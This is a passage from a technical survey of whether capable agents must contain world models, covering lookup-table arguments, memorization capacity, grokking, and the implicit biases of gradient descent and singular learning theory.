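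The amount does not depend on how far ahead the agent looks. It is the same whether rewards are summed over a few steps or averaged over an unlimited future, and even for a single step if the agent might start in any state. This is compatible with the one-step theorem of Richens and colleagues, because 46 bits of comparisons between actions need not bound any one probability.

The result covers only perfect agents, and the paper leaves near-optimal ones to future work. According to the paper, the result also doesn't establish what form a model must take inside the agent. 46 bits is just enough to write the policy down as a list of 20 actions, and that list contains all the information the theorem shows is present.

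### Models that cover only part of the environment

An imperfect agent may be unable to meet the assumption of competence at all goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove this for deterministic agents that consider only the goal and the current state. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any regret limit below 1, it exceeds that limit on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, suppose an agent succeeds at one task 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. If the chances of success multiply across tasks, it will succeed at 22 such tasks in a row less than a tenth as often.

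Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. For a transition with probability 0.5, 50 attempts and a regret of at most 0.1, their formula limits the error to 0.044. For transitions that the agent's performance does not certify, they prove that any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the environment by a non-trivial amount. Their certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so an observer can use it to check an agent in a familiar environment but not to learn how an unfamiliar one works.

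Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, restrict the model to affordances, which are pairs of a state and an action where the action is likely to do what the agent intends. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. They prove that a competent agent's policy encodes a model of the afforded actions, but the theorem does not establish whether it also encodes a model of the others.

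This theorem still applies when the agent fails some tasks. If the agent's regret exceeds 0.1 on at most 5 per cent of tasks of depth up to 1,000, the chance that a recovered probability is off by more than about 0.028 is less than one in a thousand. But the theorem assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. Real failures probably cluster, because an agent that misjudges how slippery the rug is will tend to fail many of the tasks that depend on it.

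The same researchers found that a partial model can be more useful than a full one. They used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot arm's actions in a task with three blocks. The robot finished in five steps on average when the search considered only actions that the language model judged possible, but had not finished after ten steps when the search considered all actions. The experiment had only four runs for each method, and it tested a way of planning rather than what a network learns in training.

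A model can also cover every action and still mispredict where each one leads. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that plan by estimating the value of each state. The basic step is a Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the average value of the next state, discounted for delay. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and value function in the set.

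Suppose driving over the rug takes the vacuum cleaner to the kitchen, worth 10, half the time and into a cupboard, worth 0, the other half. A model in which it always ends up in the hall, worth 5, is wrong every time, but it gives the correct average value of 5, so the vacuum cleaner plans equally well with it. If the hall's value falls to 2, the model gives a value of 2 for driving over the rug, while the correct average is still 5.

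Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, if the policies together try every action, ten independent value functions leave up to 1,000 of the model's 1,900 parameters free, and 20 leave none. This agrees with the theorems about many goals, in which an agent needs the full model only if its tasks are varied enough to make every part of it matter. Otherwise, several models serve equally well, and something other than performance must determine which one the agent has.

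Grimm and colleagues prove that, among the models an agent with limited capacity can represent, the one that best predicts the next state may not be value equivalent to the environment, even if another is.

### A table of right answers

Even when a theorem recovers the whole model, it does so from the agent's choices. Any device that makes the same choices also satisfies the theorem, including a lookup table, which stores each input with its output and does no other computation.

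For the goals in the 2025 proof, we can calculate the size of such a table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 500 attempts at each, the k in "at most k" can take 501 values, so the table needs about a million entries to specify whether to beep or flash. After the signal, the machine has to keep returning to the right state and taking the right action. This requires 380 more entries, which give the action to take in each state on the way to each other state. The machine doesn't need to count its attempts. If all the entries are correct, it performs perfectly on these goals, and an observer can recover an accurate model from it.

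The observer calculates the slip probabilities from the point where the answers switch from flashing to beeping. The machine does not calculate them or store them in its table.

Richens and colleagues grant that their theorem does not show how an agent uses the model, but they also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, meaning that building one requires learning a model of the environment. This is right as a claim about information, because whoever fills in the table needs to know the slip probabilities or have learned the right answers some other way, which may be just as hard. But it does not follow that the agent's mechanism must involve a model, because the finished table works without predicting anything.

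An experimenter who could edit the machine could tell whether it calculates its bets from a stored slip probability or looks them up in a table. Changing a stored probability from 0.3 to 0.5 would shift its answers to many questions about the rug at once, whereas changing one answer in a table would leave the others as they were. Richens and colleagues object that using such edits to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. They argue that expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to the edit assumes that it copes with interventions, and so that it already has a causal model. The objection applies to a researcher who assumes that the agent will adapt, but one who makes the edit and measures the result could find that it does not.

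Conversely, an agent can use a model that an observer cannot recover. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know its environment well but plan badly. Its choices would then violate the regret bound, and their method might fail to recover the model where a probe of the agent's activations would succeed.

The results about memory in *What Capable Agents Must Know* also leave the memory's structure open. One result, which the paper calls informational modularity, proves that when tests fall into separate groups, the memory must keep the distinctions that each group needs. A single undivided store could still hold them all. Another result proves that when an agent's situation changes in a way that reverses the right bet, its memory must register the change. The paper compares this to the way emotions influence behaviour across many tasks, but any record of the change would meet the requirement.

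Corollary 5, the paper's strongest claim about internal structure, states that two competent agents must have the same representation up to a relabelling. It assumes that both agents' regret on the same tests approaches zero, and that the tests expose every difference that matters to a clear bet. Low regret then prevents each memory from merging histories that call for different clear bets, but it does not prevent a memory from making extra distinctions. One vacuum cleaner might store only whether the kitchen door was open, while another stores the whole video of its journey. Both can bet perfectly, but we could work out the first memory from the second and not the second from the first, so they are not relabellings of each other.

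The corollary excludes the second machine by assuming minimality, which means that two histories calling for the same clear bets must lead to the same memory state. It therefore assumes half of its conclusion. Even then, the two agents match only in how they group histories, and one might calculate the grouping while the other looks it up.

Low regret does not imply minimality, and a loss that measures only the quality of the bets does not penalize keeping the extra video. This corollary can explain any similarity between trained networks' representations only if something else in training, such as limited capacity or an inductive bias towards simple solutions, removes the distinctions the tasks do not need.

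## Lookup tables, memorization and limits on size

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a lookup table to argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is intelligent. Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and programmers could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. They might keep the replies consistent by basing them on what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin the same way as the current one, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

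The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The list would be too long to store physically. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he calls arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. That reply doesn't apply to claims about trained networks, because a network has to fit on a computer.

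Block also considers a revised definition, on which a system is intelligent only if the resources it needs don't grow exponentially with the length of the task. In Block's view, this definition is no longer purely behavioural, because it sets a condition on the internal process. Recent work on selection theorems deliberately goes beyond behaviour in the same way, by assuming a limit on size as well as good performance and studying what structure follows from the two together.

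Garrabrant dealt with the lookup table by allowing the agent-like architecture to be in the history that produced it. Block's list fits this well, since its programmers needed imagination and judgement to write it. In the comments on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Alex Flint gives the example of a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses a stored exploit to take over other machines. The computer has no world model and makes no plans, but whoever wrote the exploit had a world model and made plans. Another commenter, Eigil Rischel, argues that hardly any initial states of a computer contain such an exploit, so an explanation has to include the programmer. Flint answers that a competent programmer is even less likely than an exploit to form by chance.

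A language model's history includes the people who wrote its training text, and they had world models. Garrabrant's conjecture could therefore be true of every language model, and we would still learn nothing from it about the network's own mechanism.

### Limiting the length of the program

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, looks for a condition that rules out lookup tables. Suppose we run every policy in every environment of some class and discard those that score too low. Some tables will survive, but a table needs a row for every sequence of observations it might receive as input. With ten possible observations at each step, 20 steps require 10²⁰ rows. Altair therefore also discards every policy whose description exceeds a certain length.

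If the length limit is too strict, no policy that performs well will remain. Altair therefore sets it no lower than the length of some actual agent, meaning a program with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The hope is that the remaining policies become more agent-like as the running time and required score increase and the permitted length decreases. Ideally, someone could then calculate the minimum agent structure a network must have from its parameter count, running time and score.

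As Altair says, this is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined the amount of agent structure. Short programs can also do well without being agents. For example, the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit in a maze without loops. Altair therefore requires a diverse class of environments, much as the theorems about many goals rely on varied tasks.

Diversity may not be enough either. Flint describes a program that starts with a plan, samples many possible models of the world, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to the models that fit the evidence better. Repeating this should lead it to the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans, but it never stores a best model or an overall set of beliefs. Flint expects it to need more computation than that agent, so a limit on running time might exclude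 it where a limit on program length would not.

### The smallest possible table

Alfred Harwood, who worked with Altair on the formalization, calculates how long a program must be to contain a lookup table. Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of each input and each output, and searches the list for a match. The representations can be short codes. The program can tell where one code ends and the next begins only if the code lengths satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, which requires the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all the codes to be at most 1, where l is the length of each code. Making some codes shorter therefore forces others to be longer. The total length is smallest when an entry that makes up a fraction p of the table gets a code of log₂(1/p) bits.

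A table of four inputs with four different outputs has eight entries. Each entry is an eighth of the table and needs 3 bits, so the table needs 24 bits. If all four inputs share one output, that output makes up half the entries and needs only 1 bit each time, so the total falls to 16 bits. In general, K inputs with K different outputs need at least 2K log₂(2K) bits. If a program of 100,000 bits gives the right answer to 3,900 inputs with different outputs, it can't be a table in Harwood's sense. The program may still compute a different function from the one we had in mind, since the two functions could agree on those 3,900 inputs.

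The bound also assumes that the table stores its inputs. The vacuum cleaner's table for the bets in the 2025 proof has about a million questions, each with the answer "beep" or "flash". By Harwood's formula, it needs about 23 million bits. But if the machine keeps the answers in a fixed order and works out from each question where to look, it needs only one bit per answer, or about a million bits. A commenter raised this kind of case, and Harwood agreed that excluding tables from every part of a program depends on how many different outputs it gives. Here there are only two outputs, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

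Under a tighter size limit, the obvious way to shrink this machine's table is to store a world model. For each transition, nine bits are enough to record the value of k at which the right answer switches from "flash" to "beep", so 18,000 bits can replace the million answers. Dividing each recorded value by the 500 attempts gives the transition probability to within 0.002. The compressed machine has a world model and uses it, since editing one of these values would change many answers at once. This doesn't prove that every program of that size must work the same way.

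The machine's list of 380 actions for getting from state to state takes up only about 900 bits. A planner that worked out these routes from the probabilities might well be longer, so a limit on length could favour keeping the list. Harwood notes that a table can be the shortest program when there are few inputs.

Mixtures of rules and tables can also be far shorter than any pure table. To square the last digit of a whole number, a program can discard all the other digits and look up the answer in a table with ten rows. This program works for numbers of any length, and Harwood counts it as really computing the function, because discarding the other digits captures something about how the function works. One commenter replied that almost all real programs are such mixtures, and that a program's algorithm usually matters more than whether it contains a table.

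### How much a network can store

To apply this to neural networks, we need to know how much they can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small language models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens (units of text) drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. They added up the improvement over chance across all the sequences, and increased the number of sequences until the total stopped rising.

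The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.5 bits to 3.8. The 3.6-bit figure is a lower bound on what the networks could hold, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports recent estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

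If the figure holds for larger models, an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 29 billion bits. Even with the experiment's small vocabulary, there are 2¹¹⁰⁰, or about 10³³¹, possible prompts of 100 tokens. The model could not store one bit for each of these prompts, or even for each of Block's 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences. It could not store all its training data either. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would give it about 0.002 bits of storage per token.

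Most possible prompts are gibberish, however, and people check a model's answers to only a tiny fraction of the rest. Harwood's bound counts only tested inputs. For a capacity of 29 billion bits, ruling out a table would take about half a billion different correct answers, or about four billion if we count every bit of the model's 32-gigabyte file. A pure table is implausible for a model that copes with whatever its users type, but the model could still store answers to many common questions.

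### Why networks memorize

Networks can memorize. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after replacing the labels with random ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, reports that such training still reaches over 90 per cent accuracy on the training images. No rule connects the images to random labels, so the networks must have stored the labels. The same kind of network and training method can therefore produce either something close to a lookup table or a classifier that works on new images, depending on the data.

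Feldman argues that memorizing is often the best strategy even when the labels are real. A network has memorized a label if it gets the label right but probably wouldn't have if that example had been left out of training. Suppose a set of bird photographs has just one picture of a certain owl seen from behind. Such views may be so rare that the network will never be shown another, or common enough that several will turn up later. The network can't determine which from one example. Ignoring the example risks errors on every later picture of that kind, whereas memorizing its label does little harm.

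Under the theorem, an algorithm's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ for each example that is the only one of its kind in the data and that the algorithm fails to fit. τ is the average true frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the nth most common kind is 1/n as frequent as the most common. τ is then about 0.47/50,000, and about 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten possible labels, an algorithm that guesses on these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong, which puts its error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15 per cent.

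This is a selection theorem of a kind, but good performance here requires storing individual answers. Its main assumption is that the label of a rare example can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Where a rule also covers the rare cases, as in arithmetic, the model doesn't have to memorize anything. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

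Some supporting evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by preventing a network from memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites an experiment in which such a method reduced accuracy from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on pictures of house numbers, but only from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits, which are less varied. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

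### When a rule replaces stored answers

Sometimes a network memorizes first and finds a general rule later. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and named it grokking. They trained small networks on some of the possible sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on the sums they hadn't seen. Much later in training, they began to get those right too.

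A common explanation involves weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A network needs larger parameters to store more answers, but a rule for computing them needs parameters of the same size however many examples it covers. For modular addition, researchers have found networks whose rule uses trigonometry. Once there are enough examples, the rule achieves the same accuracy as stored answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay gradually pushes the network towards the rule.

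Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, add that speed matters as well as size. They trained networks of many sizes on half of all the division problems modulo a prime number. With the prime 113, there are 6,328 training examples, and the answers would take about 43,000 bits to store if they followed no rule. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store only 0.785 bits per parameter, so storing the answers this way would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved nearly all the training and unseen problems had slightly fewer. By the argument from size, gradient descent had therefore found something more compact than the list of answers.

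Networks somewhat larger than needed to store the whole list learned to solve new problems without delay, and only much larger ones went through a period of memorizing first. To find out why, Song and Ye timed how long each network took to fit an equal amount of random data. Their fitted curve gives about 3,100 passes through the data when the data filled half of a network's capacity, and about 37 when it filled a tenth. A small network can therefore learn the rule before it has had time to memorize the list, while a large one memorizes first. The size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule was correlated with the size at which grokking began, but the two did not coincide.

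The researchers extrapolated their curves and predicted that, for primes above about 168, no size of network would consistently show the delay. The networks they trained with the primes 197 and 199 confirmed this prediction. The result covers only one kind of small network on one kind of task, but it makes a limit like Altair's look less essential. A network with room for a table can still learn a rule, because the rule is quicker to learn.

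Morris and colleagues found a different pattern with ordinary text. As they increased the amount of training text, their models stored details of individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to get better at predicting new passages. The difference may arise because a short rule accounts for every example in arithmetic, whereas much of a text is particular to it. With enough text and duplicates removed, the models could complete passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so whatever they could still reproduce came from general patterns rather than stored copies.

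### Are language models tables of circuits?

*Against LLM Reductionism* (2023) lists "massive look-up tables" among the common descriptions of language models and criticizes such comparisons. Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) defends a version of the idea, in which a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. Cunningham's example is "chmess", a chess variant with slightly different rules. A typical person would be only somewhat worse at chmess than at chess, while a typical model would be far worse.

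Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, provide some evidence that these models have not fully learned the rules behind simple problems. They varied such problems without changing their structure or difficulty. The scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, still fluctuated strongly, though these models did better than ordinary language models. A system that had fully learned the rule would not be so sensitive to the wording.

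Models can also answer questions whose answers they have not stored. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives a prompt stating that 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, then asking for 8 + 3. A language model answers 12, having picked up from the two examples that it should add one to each sum. In a much harder case in May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, without having stored the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions this success but describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled.

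Cunningham can reply that a model also succeeds at a rare task if it can break the task down into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any task, including a new proof, can be broken into familiar steps. Unless someone measures similarity independently of whether the model succeeds, every success can count as sufficient similarity. The theory is also about behaviour, so a model could fit it perfectly and still work by rules that apply only near its training data.

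In a more mechanistic version of the table view, the network stores circuits that each do a few steps of computation, and combines them as needed. Anthropic's researchers found something like this when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). One part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like a table of single-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 rows, but a table for the last digits needs only 100.

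The network uses the same circuit in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, for example, the circuit adds the 6 to the 9 of 1959, the year before the journal began, and the network predicts 1995 as the year. When the researchers replaced the circuit's 6 + 9 with 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Like the program that squares last digits, the circuit is a small table inside a more general procedure.

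How much such circuits can do depends on how the network chains them. The network computes each new token in a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another. A model that writes out its reasoning escapes much of this limit, because later steps can build on earlier ones. An ordinary processor also chooses from a short list of simple instructions, and it can run a chess program, a weather simulation or a lookup table. We therefore can't tell whether a network's circuits together form a world model just from knowing that they are short.

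## What gradient descent prefers among equally good solutions

When a rule and a table of answers fit the training data equally well, the training process must explain why a network ends up with one rather than the other, because performance cannot. Researchers have described which solutions training tends to reach in terms of the margin by which a classifier gets its answers right, the share of parameter space a solution takes up, and how precisely training must set the parameters. These accounts concern runs that reach a good solution, and not every run does.

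### Runs that never reach the optimum

*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves that training a fully connected network can fail to reach the lowest achievable loss, however long it runs. The loss is an average over all the examples that could occur, so the failure is not due to a lack of data. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. It assumes random starting parameters, bounded inputs and a best answer that varies with the input.

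It also assumes that the response of the network's units has a flat stretch. A common type of unit, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if not. By chance, every unit in some layer may start with a negative total for every possible input. That layer then outputs only zeros, so the network gives the same answer to every input. Slightly changing a parameter in that layer or an earlier one doesn't change the output, so the gradient for those parameters is zero and training never moves them. Training can still change the later layers, but only to improve that constant answer.

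The theorem guarantees only that this has some chance of happening. Part of the proof concerns layers whose weights and biases all start negative, which is enough to silence any ReLU layer after the first. If positive and negative starts are equally likely, a layer of two units fed by two others has four weights and two biases, so its chance of being silent is at least 1 in 64. A network with 200 such layers has a more than 95 per cent chance of containing a silent one. Do and colleagues prove that failure becomes almost certain in networks that are deep enough for their width. The risk is negligible in wide networks. For any input, each unit has an even chance of a negative total, so the chance that a layer of 1,000 units is silent is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

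A silent network would also do badly on any reasonable test. Runs that get stuck this way don't affect theorems that assume a bound on regret, because the network would not meet the bound. Other theorems, such as the good regulator theorem, describe strictly optimal systems, and we cannot assume that training produces such systems.

### The largest margin

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out exactly which solution gradient descent approaches in a simple case. Their classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, then answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if negative. The data are separable, meaning some choice of weights gets every training example right.

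For each example, let u be the score if the right answer is "yes" and minus the score if it is "no". The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), shrinks as u grows but never reaches zero. Once every answer is right, scaling up all the weights reduces the loss further, so training makes the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the answers. Soudry and colleagues prove that this direction converges to the one with the largest classification margin, where the margin is the smallest u among the training examples when the weight vector has length 1.

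One of their examples has "yes" points at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), with "no" points at their mirror images through the origin. Each mirror image has the same u as its original, so we only need to follow the two "yes" points. The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly, with a margin of 0.5. Equal weights, scaled to length 1, give both points a u of 1.41, the largest possible margin.

Suppose training has reached the weights (4, 0). The point (0.5, 1.5) has a u of 2, and (1.5, 0.5) has a u of 6. Each step adds every point to the weights, scaled in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵘ). This factor is 0.12 for the first point and 0.0025 for the second, so the point closer to being misclassified has 48 times as much influence. The second weight therefore grows almost three times as fast as the first, and the direction turns towards equal weights.

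The limit does not depend on where training starts, unlike in the earlier example with the loss (a + b − 10)², where different starts led to different solutions. But convergence can be very slow. In general, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, while the distance from the best direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million can cut the loss a thousandfold while only halving that distance.

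Soudry and colleagues saw signs of the same process in an image classifier that the theorem does not cover. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, its error rate on new images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, although its training error had reached zero by pass 2,000. Meanwhile, its loss on the new images more than doubled. A possible explanation from the theory is that growing weights make the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes, which increases the loss.

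Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses that shrink too slowly as u grows. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) covers many non-linear networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. For example, doubling the parameters of a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by eight.

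For such networks, the margin problem is to find the smallest parameters that give every training example a u of at least 1. The theorem shows that gradient descent approaches a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving this problem. Every optimal solution satisfies these conditions, but other parameters may too, so the network need not have the largest possible margin.

The solution that training reaches also depends on the optimizer. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam classified all the training examples correctly but did not converge to the largest-margin direction. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that methods in a broad family each favour a large margin relative to a different measure of the parameters' size. That measure is the usual length for ordinary gradient descent, and the size of the largest single parameter for a method that uses only the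 sign of each gradient. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains that a large margin helps to guarantee good performance on new data, but a large margin does not single out one internal structure. Soudry and colleagues note that non-linear networks can have many equivalent largest-margin solutions.

### The share of parameter space

According to the volume hypothesis, the bias toward solutions that generalize comes from the network rather than from gradient descent. Among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up far more of the parameter space. If so, almost any method of finding a good fit should generalize. The simplest such method, Guess and Check, draws parameters at random until the training loss is low enough. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes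 an experiment in which this kind of method generalized about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks.

A tiny network illustrates why volumes differ. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so its slope is ab. If a and b are random numbers between −1 and 1, the slope lies between −0.1 and 0.1 about 33 per cent of the time, but between 0.8 and 1 only about 1 per cent of the time. The slope is small if either factor is small, but it is near 1 only if both factors are near 1 or both are near −1. Functions whose output barely depends on the input therefore have about 30 times the volume of functions with slopes between 0.8 and 1, although the two ranges of slopes are equally wide.

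In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared training with random sampling on a larger scale. They trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, stopped when it got all 10,000 training images right, and recorded its answers on 100 other images. They did this a million times from different random starts. Guess and Check would have taken far too long on 10,000 images, so they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random parameters.

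There are about 10³⁰ ways to label the 100 images, but the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the trained networks and 90 per cent of the random samples. The two methods' probabilities for each of these labellings usually agreed to within a factor of ten. On average, the trained networks mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the images and the random samples 1.61 per cent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts, although the optimizer and its settings also have some effect.

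*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measured the volumes around individual solutions. Solutions that fit the training data but generalized badly had much smaller volumes, which could explain why ordinary training does not find them.

According to the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), however, the match between training and sampling requires the weights in all but the last layer to stay close to their starting values, as they do in very wide networks. On a harder set of photographs, a trained network and the corresponding random samples had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. The samples misclassified two of the images about 75 per cent of the time, while the trained network did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Mingard attributes such differences to the way training changed the features that the earlier layers compute. This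 limits the hypothesis's relevance to world models, because it works best where training hardly changes the inside of the network.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that volume is sometimes not enough. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of one row, as in a multiplication table, and the table has rank one. A 5 × 5 table of this kind has 25 entries but only nine free numbers, so 15 weighted sums can be enough if the learner finds the pattern. The model is a product of matrices, which works like a network with one layer per matrix.

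As the layers get wider, the results of Guess and Check on the unmeasured part of the table become no better than those of random parameters that ignore the data. The entries of a random product behave more and more like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements doesn't help predict the rest. Gradient descent from a small random start provably succeeds in one such case, a two-layer linear network. Adding depth improves Guess and Check, because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so a random product that fits the measurements usually matches the whole table. The proof for deep networks covers only linear networks and tables of rank one.

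Experiments on more ordinary networks had also given conflicting results on whether Guess and Check matches gradient descent. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that these experiments had used different amounts of data, and estimated how many parameter settings in networks with binary parameters reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume may therefore explain more when networks are trained on more data.

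None of these comparisons concerns how a network produces its answers. Mingard and colleagues, for example, treated two networks as the same if they gave the same answers on 100 images, even if one calculated the answers and the other looked them up.

### Simple solutions first

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A Bayesian learner does not pick one setting of the parameters. It gives every setting a probability, based on a prior and on how well that setting predicts the data. The total probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to e⁻ᶠ, where F is the region's free energy. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give Watanabe's formula for it, which is approximately

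F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss per example at the region's best point, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the set of good settings shrinks as we demand a loss closer to the minimum. With the loss (a + b − 10)², the good settings form a strip along a line. If we tolerate only a hundredth as much loss, the strip becomes ten times narrower, so its area shrinks as the square root of the tolerance, and λ is ½. With the loss (a − 5)² + (b − 5)², the good settings form a disc. The same change in tolerance shrinks its area by a factor of 100, so λ is 1. Both models have two parameters, but the second needs them set more precisely. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in this theory a simpler solution is one with a smaller λ, not one with fewer parameters.

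Suppose a vacuum cleaner could learn a crude model of a house, with a loss of 0.11 per example and a λ of 10, or a detailed model, with a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 30. The formula gives these free energies:

| Examples n | Crude model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 307 |
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,276 |
| 19,800 | 2,277 | 2,277 |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,345 |

The crude model has the lower free energy until about 19,800 examples, even though it always predicts slightly worse. Around that point, the odds go from ten to one in its favour to ten to one against it within about 500 examples. The terms that the formula leaves out would shift the crossover somewhat. If two models have the same loss, more data never reverses the preference. According to *Patterning* (2026), λ then determines which one the Bayesian learner favours.

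Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of the loss. The extended theory predicts that an agent learns simple policies with high regret first and more complex policies with low regret later. They trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose sharply. If training had stopped at the middle stage, the agent would have made little use of the cheese's location, even though it could see the cheese.

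The main objection is that engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. In the formula, n counts examples, but a training run may take many steps on the same examples. A Bayesian learner also weighs every region at once, while gradient descent follows one path and can get stuck. *Math for AI safety* acknowledges that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning.

Defenders can point to the noise that random batches add to SGD. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that if this noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD would sample parameters much as a Bayesian learner does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) relies on similar assumptions, including small steps and noise that changes slowly across parameter space. Real training may not satisfy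 these assumptions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that idealized noise pulls gradient descent towards more singular solutions, which singular learning theory counts as simpler.

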